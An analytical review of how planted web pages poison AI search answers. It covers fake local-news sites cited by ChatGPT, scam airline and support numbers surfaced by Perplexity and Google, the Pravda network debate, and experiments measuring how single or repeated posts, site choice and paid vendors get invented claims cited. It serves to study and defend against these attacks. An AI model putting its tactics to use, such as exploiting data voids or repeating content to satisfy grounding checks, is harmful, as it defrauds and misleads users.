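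The case with the best figures involves a group of political websites made to look like local newspapers. Huo (2026) reported on them for NPR in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, published in October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections. The security firm VisionHeight had identified 37 of the sites, mostly promoting Democrats, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). Ten of the sites each promoted one candidate in a competitive US House race. Each of those candidates was also the only subject of a second site, which published opinion articles urging people to vote for that candidate.

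One of the ten sites, the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, had published 16 stories, all about Sean McCann, the Democrat in Michigan's 4th Congressional District. When NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in the district cared about affordability, it listed McCann first, said he had the most detailed published plan, and linked to the *Beacon*. Across the test, ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, about half of the total. Google's products did not promote the sites.

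The dozens of sites were spread over so many contests that a voter's question about one district might match only one or two of them, so the campaign looks more like a collection of narrow cases than a single large one. A House race has genuine competing pages, including the candidates' own websites, but far fewer of them will compare the candidates on affordability. Google's system had much the same web to draw on as the other company's, but it chose sources differently and performed better, which suggests that a shortage of pages does not make a bad answer inevitable.

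McCann may well have had the most detailed plan, but the source deceived readers by presenting one-sided promotion as local reporting. NPR could not find out who ran the sites, and nobody has measured whether the answers changed any votes.

### False customer-support numbers

The best evidence of direct harm comes from fraud. Someone who wants to change a flight or recover a payment asks AI search for the company's phone number, gets a scammer's number, and calls it. The technique predates AI search. Gizmodo notes that con artists had been planting false numbers in Google's ordinary results for years.

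In December 2025, the AI security company Aurascape (2025) described what it believed was the first systematic campaign of this kind against AI search. Criminals had put false airline phone numbers on hacked government and university websites, blogs, YouTube and the review site Yelp. Frank on Fraud's *AI Search Poisoning* reports that when the researchers asked Perplexity for the official Emirates reservations number, it gave them the number of a scam call center. It also reports that Google's AI Overview gave false numbers for Emirates, with booking instructions and ten sources, some of which appeared to be government and university pages.

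Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* found false support numbers aimed at users of Apple Pay, Venmo and Cash App, and some of those numbers appeared in AI answers. Criminals used false support numbers again in the Dark Sourcery campaign of September 2026.

These campaigns had to use many planted pages because Emirates is a large airline with an official website. Repetition makes a search more likely to retrieve one of the pages. It also gets around Google's rule that AI Overviews should show only what top web results support, because a criminal who puts the same number in ten places has supplied that support. The ten links under the Emirates answer would also have reassured a careful user who judged the answer by how many sources it had.

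Particle.news' *Google's AI Search Surfaced Scam Support Numbers, Prompting Company Action* summarizes a report that a customer of Swiggy, an Indian delivery company, lost more than $3,400 after calling a number that Google had supplied. Swiggy offers support only by chat, so every page that listed a support number for it was wrong. The customer's question was therefore narrower than it seemed, even though millions of people know the company and many pages discuss it. In a second case, Alex Rivlin called a false number while looking for help from the cruise line Royal Caribbean, but spotted the bogus charges in time. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Reduce Publisher Traffic and Enable Fraud* (2025) also records that users lost money after trusting false numbers from Google's and OpenAI's systems.

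Planting a fake phone number is especially effective because it looks as plausible as a real one, whereas a model may detect that a geologist would not recommend eating rocks.

### Kremlin-linked sites and the case for flooding

The longest argument over real cases concerns the Pravda network. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes the network as about 150 sites that target 49 countries in dozens of languages and republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, reported that chatbots repeated the network's falsehoods in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. NewsGuard concluded that Russia was publishing in bulk to influence AI systems.

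Alyukov and colleagues ran their audit a month later to test that conclusion. They criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, choosing obscure ones, and counting some answers that warned users about a false claim as repeating it. Of the 416 answers they collected in English from Manchester and Bern, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. They attribute the few links to Pravda sites to data voids rather than to mass publication.

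In the audit, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims, but it never linked to a Pravda site. The audit's main evidence for data voids is where Pravda links appeared, yet most of the false answers had no such link. Some of those answers could have come from other websites that carried the same claims, or from the model making things up, which the researchers could not rule out.

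Of the 30 answers that linked to Pravda without using the link to support the false claim, only one identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. Around a third presented the network as one side in a set of conflicting reports, which gives it undeserved credibility.

The first evidence of flooding is that the Pravda network publishes a huge amount of material with little original content. An earlier report by the American Sunlight Project, a research group, had warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes NewsGuard's description of the strategy as "infiltrating the retrieved data" of chatbots. NewsGuard's case therefore doesn't depend on the falsehoods entering training data.

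A large network also picks up references from other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), a joint investigation with the Finnish company CheckFirst, found links to Pravda among Wikipedia's sources and in X's Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts. ISD's *Link by link* found hundreds of web pages that cited the network, including some on the sites of *The Washington Post* and several universities. Some of those pages cited it to expose it, but a search engine that treats links as a sign of reputation may not distinguish well between a link that recommends a site and one that warns against it.

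The most persuasive point in favor of flooding is that it can create data voids. A fabricated story includes invented details, such as the names of laboratories or the number of soldiers involved, that nobody else has written about. The more stories a network publishes, the more questions exist for which it is the only source. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create voids artificially. McKenzie Sadeghi's *AI and Data Voids* (2025), which takes NewsGuard's side, also describes propagandists exploiting gaps in online information. Both sides agree that the gaps matter and disagree mainly about how much of the results to attribute to the Russian operators.

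Later evidence has not settled whether the data-void explanation is right. Riddle Russia interprets a study by ISD, a research group on extremism and disinformation, as support for it. Yet in that study, questions about NATO and about peace talks over Ukraine produced links to pro-Kremlin sources far more often than questions about Ukrainian refugees did. Journalists have covered NATO and the peace talks extensively, so a simple shortage of pages seems unlikely to explain the difference.

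In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions about 15 false claims from Russia, China and Iran (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than the first page of ordinary search results. The AI summaries above search results did worse. Google's debunked most of the claims it addressed, while Bing's failed to debunk most of them.

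That is a good result for the chatbots, given that propagandists had spent another year publishing. Flooding the web is probably not enough to steer most answers. However, NewsGuard had already researched every claim in the test, and the chatbots might have done worse on claims that no fact-checker had noticed.

When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Meta AI did warn that no official source confirmed the numbers, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

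Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR about a working paper that found AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce. That finding is consistent with both explanations. To separate them, researchers would have to vary the number of planted pages while holding the number of genuine pages constant, which they can't do by auditing an existing propaganda network.

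### How often it happens

These cases prove that planted pages can get false claims into AI answers, including answers from the largest companies, and that criminals have made money from it. They are a poor guide to how often it happens, because a reporter usually has no story if a fake page has no effect. Notopoulos's failure became known because she was challenging a famous success, and others may have tried and given up without telling anyone.

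Companies also tend to change the answers that journalists show them. The failed searches NPR sent to Microsoft stopped producing AI summaries, and Google said some of its responses had already been updated. This is good for users, but it prevents anyone from repeating the original test many times.

NPR's two tests report results out of a known total, which makes them more useful than a screenshot. But the rates depend on the questions, and the journalists chose theirs because propaganda or a suspicious network was already there to find. Google complained that the questions in the July test were rare and didn't represent normal use. That is a fair objection to any estimate for all users, but it is less reassuring for people who ask rare questions.

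The known cases probably also misrepresent how many pages it takes to steer an answer. Most of the single-page successes are harmless stunts that their creators announced, while the frauds and political campaigns used many pages. One page may rarely be enough to make a fraud worthwhile. But investigators find campaigns by noticing the same phone number or page design across many sites, and a single page that misled a few hundred people about one supplement would give them nothing to match.

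## A controlled test with one planted page per topic

Guerra and colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi invented 56 subjects about which the web had little or nothing, published one page on each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. Unlike most press reports, they counted failures as well as successes. The pages turned up in 31% of the answers. This figure depends heavily on which websites carried the pages, and it includes some answers that would not have misled anybody.

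### From red aircraft to nine answers

Two members of the team drafted 90 ideas for data voids, covering the five types that Golebiewski and boyd described and subjects from business, health, law, politics and technology. Each idea came with three to five markers. The other members asked ChatGPT about each idea and normally kept it only if the model searched the web and reported finding little or nothing. They rejected a made-up medical regimen because it could have hurt somebody who found the page, and "hysteria", which was meant to be an outdated term, because people still use it. This left 56 ideas.

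One claim that survived was that small aircraft are always red. It was false, but it was tied to a real event, the 2026 Singapore Airshow. The researchers used ChatGPT to write all 56 pages, and this one was a news article with an author, a date and a location. As markers, the article named a Professor Benji Nato and the "AeroColor Safety Study 2025", in which he had supposedly shown that red stands out best in humid haze.

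The team then asked about the aircraft as a visitor to the show might, in neutral, excited and skeptical tones. In the neutral version, the visitor mentioned being at the airshow and asked, "Why are so many small aircraft painted all red?" The team put each version to three AI systems, which gave nine answers for each void and 504 in total. Of the nine answers about red aircraft, six linked to the planted page in the text, two included it only in their list of sources, and one left it out. Guerra and colleagues count the eight that included the page as successes.

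The models' training provided some basis for rejecting the premise, since it covers small aircraft well and most small aircraft are not red. But the user claimed to have seen red ones at a particular event, which a model cannot check, and asked only why they were red. The search about Trump and rabies had the same form.

The researchers asked ChatGPT about 23 of the voids before publishing any pages, to see how it would answer without them. It denied that 17 of them existed and connected the other six to real concepts. Three of those six answers also contained unsourced claims, so a question about something nonexistent can produce a false answer even when nobody has planted a page.

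The team collected the 504 answers after the pages had been online for 25 days. It had asked the questions daily and waited until at least 80% of the voids gave the same result as the day before on each of the three systems. Still, between 23% and 34% of the voids, depending on the system, changed result at least once over the last five days. These figures include 15 voids whose pages no system ever found. If those pages were absent on all five days, the share for the other 41 voids was between 32% and 46%. Evidently, answers can change from one day to the next even when few pages compete.

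### The website mattered, mostly to Gemini

The researchers put 20 pages on a website more than six years old. They put another 21 on new sites and submitted those pages to Google by hand. The last 15 went on new sites that they left for crawlers to discover. The table shows the share of answers in which the planted page appeared.

| System | Established site | New sites, submitted | New sites, not submitted |
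|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 78% | 14% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 38% | 43% | 0% |
| Sonar Pro | 52% | 30% | 0% |
| All three | 56% | 29% | 0% |

Without the 15 undiscovered pages, the overall success rate rises from 31% to 42.3%. The higher figure is a better guide to what a publisher could expect after getting a page indexed. The undiscovered pages show that putting a page online may achieve nothing for weeks. Liu and colleagues had a similar result with a self-hosted WordPress blog, which went uncited for a week even after 40 posts.

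Guerra and colleagues express the effect of the website as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. An odds ratio is the odds in one condition divided by the odds in another. They compared each kind of website with the average across all three, after adjusting for the other factors in the experiment. The odds ratio was 17.5 for the established site, 3.4 for the submitted pages and 0.02 for the rest.

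The figure of 17.5 is less meaningful than it looks because the average includes the undiscovered pages, which had no successes in 135 answers. That is too few answers to tell odds of one in a thousand from odds of one in a million. The statistical model still produces some low estimate for those pages, and the lower it is, the larger the other two ratios become. Dividing 17.5 by 3.4 avoids most of this problem and puts the odds of success on the established site at about five times the odds for submitted pages on new sites.

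Gemini accounts for most of that advantage. Its success rate fell from 78% on the established site to 14% on the new ones, while ChatGPT's was slightly higher on the new ones. Gemini searches Google, and Google had indexed both groups of pages within two days, so missing index entries probably don't explain the drop. Google may have ranked the new sites lower, or Gemini may not have used them when they appeared in the results.

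These opposite patterns also complicate the finding that the choice of AI system made no detectable difference. Across all the pages, the success rate was 33% for Gemini and 30% for each of the other two systems. But the researchers' statistical model estimates a single effect for each system, averaged over all the websites, and this average hides large differences between systems on particular sites. Gemini was twice as likely as ChatGPT to include the planted page when it was on the established site, but only a third as likely when it was on a submitted new site. Guerra and colleagues conclude that users could not reliably protect themselves by picking a different system. That seems right as practical advice, because users can't know in advance where a planted page will be.

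The experiment can also show only so much about websites in general, because all 20 pages in the first group were on the same established site. That site differed from the new ones in its age, existing links, reputation and how Google indexed it, and the researchers can't tell which of these helped. The pages in each group were also about different subjects, though the statistical adjustment should account for some of that.

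### Which gaps were easiest to fill

The type of void also made a difference. The success rates below pool the results for individual voids, and the odds ratios again compare each type with the average.

| Type of void | Voids | Success rate | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | 10 | 49% | 3.58 |
| Strategic new terms | 11 | 33% | 1.19 |
| Outdated terms | 12 | 29% | 1.10 |
| Fragmented concepts | 12 | 27% | 0.74 |
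| Problematic queries | 11 | 19% | 0.29 |

Only breaking news and problematic queries differed from the average by more than chance would readily explain. Guerra and colleagues hypothesize that breaking-news pages benefited because they were recent and connected to a real event, and that problematic queries, being loaded questions, may have made the models more cautious.

"Breaking news" is a slightly misleading name for what they tested. After the Sutherland Springs shooting, the gap in coverage closed once reporters published the facts. But the red aircraft was invented, so no reporter was going to publish the true story, and that gap was still open 25 days later. The result shows that an invented detail about a real event can be very easy to get into an answer, which supports the argument that a propaganda network creates its own data voids whenever it makes up a story. It doesn't show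 how AI search behaves in the first hours after an event.

Two of the problematic queries suggest why that type did badly. The planted pages for both were on the established site. One affirmed a conspiracy theory that governments use 5G towers to push people into rural areas, and it appeared in none of its nine answers. The other described companies deciding how to spend their marketing budgets by measuring how excited their teams were, and it appeared in eight. Many people have written rebuttals of 5G conspiracy theories, which a search can find and which will have been in a model's training data. Probably no one has written a rebuttal of team-excitement ratings. Two examples can't prove that the rebuttals made the difference, but that is what the theory of data voids would predict.

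Results varied widely between voids. Of the 41 pages that Google had indexed, eight never appeared in an answer. Six appeared in at least eight of their nine answers and supplied almost a third of all the successes. Only one page, a story about green jackets as coordinated political branding at an AI summit in New Delhi, appeared in all nine. Nearly 30% of the variation that the researchers' six factors left unexplained was between individual voids, so something unmeasured about the subjects affected the results. This clustering also makes the sample effectively smaller than 504 answers. For questions about websites or types of void, the experiment had 56 cases, with as few as ten in a group.

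### Writing style, tone and extra keywords

Forty-six of the pages had five features that the researchers expected to help: technical vocabulary, statistics, links to outside sources, an early summary and a note about safety or limitations. The other ten had none. The researchers found no detectable difference in success between the two groups, and the estimate slightly favored the pages without the features.

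The researchers chose these features because of an earlier analysis of what ChatGPT retrieved and cited when answering difficult research questions. In that analysis, technical vocabulary and statistics were each associated with about twice the odds of retrieval. One plausible reason for the discrepancy is that such features help a page rank above competing pages, and there are hardly any competing pages in a data void. The earlier analysis was also purely correlational, and ten pages is a small comparison group.

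The tone of the question had little effect on whether the planted page appeared. The page appeared in 34% of answers to excited questions, 31% of answers to neutral ones and 28% of answers to skeptical ones. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Guerra and colleagues also ran equivalence tests, which estimate how large an effect the data can rule out, because failing to detect an effect isn't evidence that there is none. The tests ruled out a doubling or halving of the odds for page features, tone and choice of system. They also ruled out a change by a factor of 1.5 for ChatGPT, Sonar Pro and neutral questions.

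That is still a wide range. Starting from a success rate of 31%, doubling the odds would raise it to about 47%, and halving them would lower it to about 18%. A much smaller effect could still matter to a company paying for GEO. The tests also compare each condition with an average, so two conditions can differ more from each other than either does from the average. For example, the odds of success for excited questions were an estimated 1.7 times the odds for skeptical ones.

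Adding keywords to the question may have helped more. Someone promoting a subject in a forum will pass on some of the planted page's vocabulary to readers, and the researchers imitated this by adding two phrases from each page to its neutral question. The overall success rate rose from 31% to 39%, with gains on all three systems and the largest on ChatGPT, from 29% to 39%. Asking the model to prioritize newer discussions raised the overall rate to 34% but left ChatGPT's rate unchanged. The gain from keywords is small, at 13 more successes in 168 answers, but it makes sense because a question that shares more words with the page gives the search more to match.

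### How many of the answers would mislead someone

Of the 156 successes, 144 had a link to the planted page in the text, five used the page's content without a link, and seven only listed the page among the sources. Readers of those seven answers would have seen the false claim only if they opened the link.

Of the remaining 149 answers, 40 contained some hedge or warning, for example that the claim was unconfirmed or that the source was not official. The other 109 drew on a planted page and gave the reader no sign of a problem. They make up about 22% of the 504 answers, or 30% of the answers about pages that Google had indexed. The 22% figure is a better measure than 31% of how often AI search presented an invention as ordinary information.

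Even the 22% is approximate. If an answer linked to the planted page in its text, the researchers counted the page as cited without checking which of its claims the answer repeated. They searched for the markers only in answers without such a link. An answer could therefore have linked to the aircraft article without mentioning Professor Nato or the study. Some of the planted pages were also mostly right. The page about a "Procedural Risk Acknowledgment Protocol" described informed consent under a new name, so an answer that explained informed consent and cited the page would have told the user something broadly true. The figure could also be too low, because a brief remark that a source is unofficial counts as a warning but may not stop anyone from believing the claim.

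Tone matters more when warnings are counted. Among answers that used a planted page, the models warned about the material in 41% of those to skeptical questions, compared with 25% for excited questions and 16% for neutral ones. Combined with the success rates, these figures mean that 25% of all answers to neutral questions used a planted page and gave no warning, compared with 24% for excited questions and 15% for skeptical ones. Guerra and colleagues call the benefit of skepticism weak, and it was also unreliable. When answers to skeptical questions used a planted page, ChatGPT added a warning to seven of 13 and Gemini to only five of 17. Still, adding a few words of doubt to a question reduced the share of answers that used a planted page without warning by more than a third, which is a decent improvement for little effort.

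### The missing comparison

The results cover only questions that contain the planted term or claim, and they don't apply directly to a product like Ulvexa. The researchers avoided medical advice that somebody might act on, for ethical reasons, and models may well be more careful with a supplement for children than with the color of aircraft. The closest case was probably "Microbiome Boost Therapy", a supposed quick gut treatment. Five of the nine answers about it cited the planted page, which was on one of the new sites.

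The researchers regard their success rate as a lower bound, because a real campaign could publish several pages that seem to confirm one another. That is reasonable for the subjects they tested, which they chose for their lack of competition, but a promoter whose subject already has some genuine coverage might do worse even with several pages.

The models have also changed. The team tested GPT-5.2 on ChatGPT's website, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Sonar Pro through their programming interfaces. In June 2026, GitHub announced in *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex deprecated* (2026) that it was withdrawing GPT-5.2 from most of its coding assistant, and suggested GPT-5.5 instead. A user on OpenAI's forum complained of losing GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT too, in the thread *GPT-5.2 disappeared from ChatGPT without advance notice*. Google has also released newer models. This experiment can't show whether newer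 models would warn users more often, or search more persistently and find the planted page more often.

The experiment's most important gap is that it had no well-covered topics for comparison. All 56 subjects were voids, so the results can't show how much of the success was due to the lack of competing pages. The researchers included one claim tied to a heavily covered story, a nonsensical one about an acrylic-nails company and the Epstein files. It succeeded in one of nine answers, and that answer used the page's content without linking to it.

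This is only an anecdote, as the researchers themselves say, so it's weak evidence that heavy coverage protects an answer. A page about biodegradable plastic and a meeting of the International Renewable Energy Agency also succeeded just once, though that meeting gets far less attention. A page about a hair tool that supposedly cures headaches succeeded eight times out of nine, even though it was tied to CES, a consumer electronics show that reporters cover in great detail. The hair tool's page was on the established site and the other two were on new sites, which could explain some of the difference. But coverage of an event also gives little protection against a claim about it that no reporter has addressed.

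A fair test would hold the topic constant and vary the amount of genuine material about it. Guerra and colleagues recommend this design for future work but warn that it could mean introducing disinformation into subjects such as vaccine efficacy.

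## Planted posts on invented, commercial and widely debated topics

Liu and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, have come closest to running that test in full. In April 2026 they published similar posts on three topics: an invented engineering concept, an invented keyboard, and a question many people were already debating. They then asked ten AI search tools about all three every day for a week. Answers about the invented concept linked to the posts roughly eight times as often as answers about the debated question.

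### Three topics with nine posts each

The invented concept was the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", which supposedly cut bubble formation in fuel tanks by 94.7% in simulated weightlessness. The product was a split keyboard with a magnetic stand, and a nonexistent laboratory had supposedly found that it reduced wrist pressure by 62.3%. The debated question was whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. The posts about it quoted a fictitious firm, Nexus Workforce Analytics, as finding that AI tools already did 91.3% of the tasks once given to junior developers.

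These names and numbers were the markers. Before publishing anything, the team asked all ten tools about the concept and the keyboard, and two researchers judged whether each answer made any factual claim specific to the topic. Fewer than 5% of the tools were allowed to make such a claim, which with ten tools means none. Debated questions can't pass that check, so for those the team required that no answer already contained a marker. The team also looked for the markers with ordinary web searches.

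The marker lists include the topic's own name, which an answer might repeat from the question just to say that the search found nothing. The researchers evidently didn't count the name alone, because Perplexity's marker rate was zero even though it linked to the posts about the Cactus Gravity Protocol in 37% of its answers from the first link onward.

Each topic had nine posts, one on each of nine sites that host user-generated content. Seven of the sites were Chinese, and the other two were YouTube and Medium. The team picked these nine sites because the AI search tools already cited them often. Every day, the team asked each tool five questions per topic, starting with requests for general information and moving toward a decision, such as whether to buy the keyboard.

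### Why the published rates understate the gap

Liu and colleagues report their main rates "after first citation", meaning that for each tool and topic, they start counting on the day the tool first links to one of the posts. The last two columns of the table are estimates for all answers collected during the week.

| Topic | Tools that linked to a post | Citation rate after first citation | Marker rate after first citation | Citation rate, all answers (estimate) | Marker rate, all answers (estimate) |
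|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% | 39% | 20% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% | 9% | 1% |
| Debated question | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% | 5% | 1% |

Yuanbao, an assistant from the Chinese company Tencent, gave about 30 answers without linking to a post about the invented concept. On the last day of the week, all five of its answers linked to one. Its citation rate after first citation is 100% because the rate excludes the earlier days.

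Counting from the first link usefully separates the time a page takes to reach an index from what happens afterward, but it also excludes every tool that never linked to a post. That removes two tools for the invented concept and seven for each of the other topics, so the count leaves out most of the failures on the topics that did badly.

Including the failures in the rates requires the number of answers per topic. The team collected 1,004 answers, of which 176 linked to a post: 129 about the concept, 31 about the keyboard and 16 about the debated question. The estimates in the table assume an even split, or about 335 answers per topic. A complete week would have produced 1,050 answers, so only 46 are missing. Even if all 46 belonged to one topic, no estimate would change by more than four percentage points.

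In answers given after a planted post was first cited, the citation rate for the invented concept was 3.3 times the rate for the debated question. Over all answers, it was about eight times as high. Markers appeared in 66 answers about the concept and three about the debated question, which is a larger gap still.

### Does existing coverage explain the difference?

The three rates come from different sets of tools, but the drop also appears within individual tools. Wenxin, from the search company Baidu, was the only tool that linked to posts on all three topics. Its citation rate after first citation was 64% for the concept and 13% for each of the others. Doubao, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, fell from 86% for the concept to 26% for the keyboard, and Perplexity fell from 37% for the concept to 11% for the debated question. By contrast, Alibaba's Qwen never linked to the concept posts, but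 it linked to the keyboard posts in 57% of its answers and to the posts on the debated question in 29%.

The result for the debated question matches what the theory of data voids predicts. Many genuine pages discuss AI and programming jobs, the models learned about the subject in training, and a summary of the debate can draw on better-known statistics than one from Nexus Workforce Analytics. Even so, about one answer in twenty linked to a planted post.

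The keyboard is harder to explain, because no genuine page mentioned it either, which put the product in a data void. The most likely explanation is that other pages covered much of what the team asked. The questions started from the buyer's situation and went on to comparisons, and a search about choosing an ergonomic keyboard returns many pages about real ones.

The model's bias toward familiar names may also have contributed. Chen and Koudas gave language models product descriptions with identical facts, and changing the brand names changed how ChatGPT's model ranked the products. An answer could therefore have taken a general point about split keyboards from a planted post and recommended a familiar brand. Qwen's answers fit this explanation. Twenty of the 35 linked to a post about the keyboard, and only one contained a marker.

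These results come from only one topic of each type, so a peculiarity of the keyboard or of the Cactus Gravity Protocol could account for much of the difference. The amount of competition also varied with the subject and with what the user wanted, and Liu and colleagues say they can't isolate a single cause. The experiment used nine posts per topic, so it doesn't test the effect of a single planted page. Because the team put the same questions to the same tools day after day, the 1,004 answers carry less information than 1,004 independent ones would.

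### Ten more invented topics

The team then repeated the experiment with three posts on each of ten more invented topics. The topics were everyday things, including a television show, a soymilk shop that opens at night, a theme park and a toy. The posts went on YouTube, the Chinese news portal Sohu and CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers, which had worked best in the earlier experiment. The team collected 210 answers on each topic over seven days.

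The planted posts succeeded on nine of the ten topics. A single link or marker among a topic's 210 answers was enough to count as success, but all nine far exceeded that standard, with citation rates from 22% to 58%. Over all 2,100 answers, the citation rate was 32.4% and the marker rate was 28.8%. These rates include every tool and every day, so they can be compared with the estimated 39% and 20% for the Cactus Gravity Protocol, which had three times as many posts.

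The posts that failed were about an invented storage box for scented products. Liu and colleagues think the AI search tools misread its name or rewrote it into something else, so the searches never found the posts. An invented name helps a publisher only if the tools keep it when they rewrite the question.

These results make the three-topic comparison somewhat more convincing. Invented topics vary a lot, so a gap between any two topics could be due to chance. But the keyboard's estimated 9% and the debated question's 5% are both well below the lowest of the nine successes, even though those two topics each had nine posts instead of three.

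They also suggest that the keyboard's very low marker rate is not typical of invented products. A smart door latch and the toy, the two household products that succeeded, had marker rates of 17% and 18% over all answers, compared with about 1% for the keyboard. Still, these two and the storage box, the third household product, had the lowest citation rates of the ten topics. None of the ten was widely covered, so the replication supports the claim that narrow questions are easy to steer but doesn't show how quickly the effect fades as coverage grows.

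### Posting where AI search already looks

Liu and colleagues had first mapped which websites AI search cites so that they could choose where to post. In March 2026 they asked each of the ten tools 120 questions in Chinese and English about products, technical facts, news and opinions. The answers contained 17,211 links to 6,356 websites.

The links were concentrated on a small number of sites, much more so for some tools than others. Wenxin's 20 most-cited sites received 71% of its links, while DeepSeek's top 20 received 21%. DeepSeek never linked to a planted post in the three-topic experiment or the replication. Its wider spread of sources may have protected it, but evidence from one tool is weak.

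AI search tools often favored sites owned by the companies that made them. Baidu's sites received 24% of the links from its tool, Wenxin, almost 14 times their share on the other tools. The figures for ByteDance's sites on its tool, Doubao, were almost the same. Partly for this reason, the sites the tools linked to most overlapped little. A typical pair of tools shared six or seven of their top 20, so a publisher who wants to reach many tools has to post in several places.

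On average, eight of an AI search tool's ten most-cited sites let ordinary users publish. The team tried to open three accounts on each of 22 sites and posted harmless test articles wherever it succeeded. On 15 of the sites, opening an account and posting both had low or medium barriers, and 18 published new material within minutes or with no visible delay. Reddit was harder because many of its forums require a record of well-received posts and moderators delete many posts. Toutiao, ByteDance's news site, required at least 1,000 followers.

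The trade in paid posts provides independent evidence that the site matters. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced a network of 1,985 accounts that had published an estimated 466,357 promotional articles on three Chinese sites. They asked nine AI search tools the sort of buyers' questions the articles were written to answer. Wenxin again relied heavily on Baijiahao, Baidu's self-publishing site, which accounted for 27% of Wenxin's links in one set of questions and 41% in another.

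For the clients in the first set, the network had posted from 62 accounts on Baijiahao and 391 on Bilibili, a video site that also carries articles. The AI search tools cited 13 of the Baijiahao accounts and only four of the Bilibili ones. The Bilibili accounts had hardly any readers, with a median of nine followers. A search engine had to find the posts, and whether it did depended largely on the site.

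### Matched pairs and an ignored blog

Liu and colleagues tested the choice of site more directly with five pairs of articles about real, remote travel destinations that had little coverage. The team withheld the destinations' names. The articles in each pair had the same structure, length and timing but made conflicting claims. For example, one might praise a town's cheap local sturgeon while the other warned of pollution near the shore. The team put one article on a site that AI search often cited and the other on a site that it rarely or never cited.

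In all five pairs, a link or marker from the often-cited site appeared first. The researchers then kept adding posts on the other site to see how many it took to get any response. The best case took 20 posts, while the worst, a WordPress blog the team ran, had no citations after a week and 40 posts.

That seems to conflict with Thomas Germain's hot dog page, which worked within a day even though, as he told Scientific American, his personal website doesn't get a lot of traffic. But search engines had probably already indexed his site despite its low traffic, because he is a working reporter. Liu and colleagues don't state how old their blog was or whether any search engine had indexed it.

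The blog may have failed because it wasn't indexed, which is probably also why the new sites that Guerra and colleagues left for crawlers to find failed. It might have done better with more than a week. The subjects also differed, since nobody else had written about hot-dog-eating tech journalists, while the travel destinations had at least some genuine pages. The blog's failure is therefore weak evidence against personal websites in general, but it does show that volume doesn't reliably make up for a site that AI search doesn't use.

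### What extra posts add

On a site that AI search does cite, extra posts produced more links, but with diminishing returns. The team invented six pieces of equipment for a powered exoskeleton and published 1, 2, 5, 10, 15 and 20 posts about them, respectively, on Sohu. It then asked the ten tools five questions about each item. The answers contained 24 links to the single post about the first item and 128 links to the 20 posts about the last, or about five times as many links for 20 times as many posts.

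Even a fivefold increase in links overstates how many more users would see a planted post. If the team asked each question once, there were 50 answers per item. ChatGPT and Qwen never linked to any of the posts, so only the other 40 answers could have. A single post should get at most one link per answer, so one post had already reached 24 of those 40 answers. Twenty posts could reach at most 40, an increase of two-thirds. The rest of the growth must have come from answers that linked to several of the posts, at least three each on average, and those agreeing links would look like confirmation to a user.

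The test also used different invented items for different amounts of posting, with the posts published at different times, so it can't prove that the extra posts caused the increase. The pattern also didn't hold across tools, as Google's AI search linked to the posts only for the items that had few of them.

Publishing more posts looks even less useful where real competitors exist. Tang and colleagues picked 14 clients with long-running campaigns and found no relation between the number of posts about a client in the past year and how often answers named it. A separate check on 40 clients found none either. Companies with little visibility may buy more posts, which would hide some of the benefit. But these figures don't support an agency's promise that more posts will bring more recommendations.

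### How soon posts appear and how long they last

AI search tools can start linking to planted posts within days. Doubao linked to the Cactus Gravity Protocol posts within a day of publication, and by the tenth day it was linking to them 34 times a day. ChatGPT and Wenxin took three to five days. In the replication, four of the ten topics got their first link on the first day and five on the second.

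After eleven days, Liu and colleagues deleted all 27 posts from the three-topic experiment and kept asking questions for four more days. The number of links fell, but Doubao kept linking to the deleted posts about the Cactus Gravity Protocol for all four days. The links on the debated question were gone by the first day after the deletion. Yuanbao, which had not linked to the keyboard posts during the first week, linked to them after they were deleted.

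The researchers attribute this to stored copies and to indexes that the companies had not refreshed. A false claim can evidently keep appearing in AI search answers after a site takes down the post, and a user who tries to check the source may find a dead link. Four days is too short to show how long the effect lasts.

### Buying the same result for 14 dollars

The researchers also tested whether they could pay someone else to do this. They found 13 companies that sell visibility in AI answers, with advertised prices starting at $280 a year. They approached one vendor as scientists who wanted more attention for a new publication on "PedoSAT", an invented imaging method, and chose the cheapest option, which cost $14.

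They paid at 18:16. By 18:44 the vendor had put 13 posts on five Chinese sites, and at 19:44 Doubao cited one of them, an article on Sohu, in an answer that contained the markers. None of the ten tools had shown any of the markers before the purchase.

The vendor's accounts had a history of posts for unrelated businesses, which the researchers' accounts lacked when they tested the sites themselves. The vendor also placed four articles on Toutiao, which is closed to new accounts without a following. Barriers that stop an amateur may therefore do little against a company that maintains a stock of accounts. Because the posts belonged to the vendor's accounts, the researchers couldn't delete them and could only ask the vendor and the sites to do so.

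One purchase doesn't show how often such services work. PedoSAT had no competing pages, and Doubao had been one of the easiest tools to influence in the earlier experiments. This industry's customers mostly sell real products in crowded markets, where influencing AI answers is much harder.

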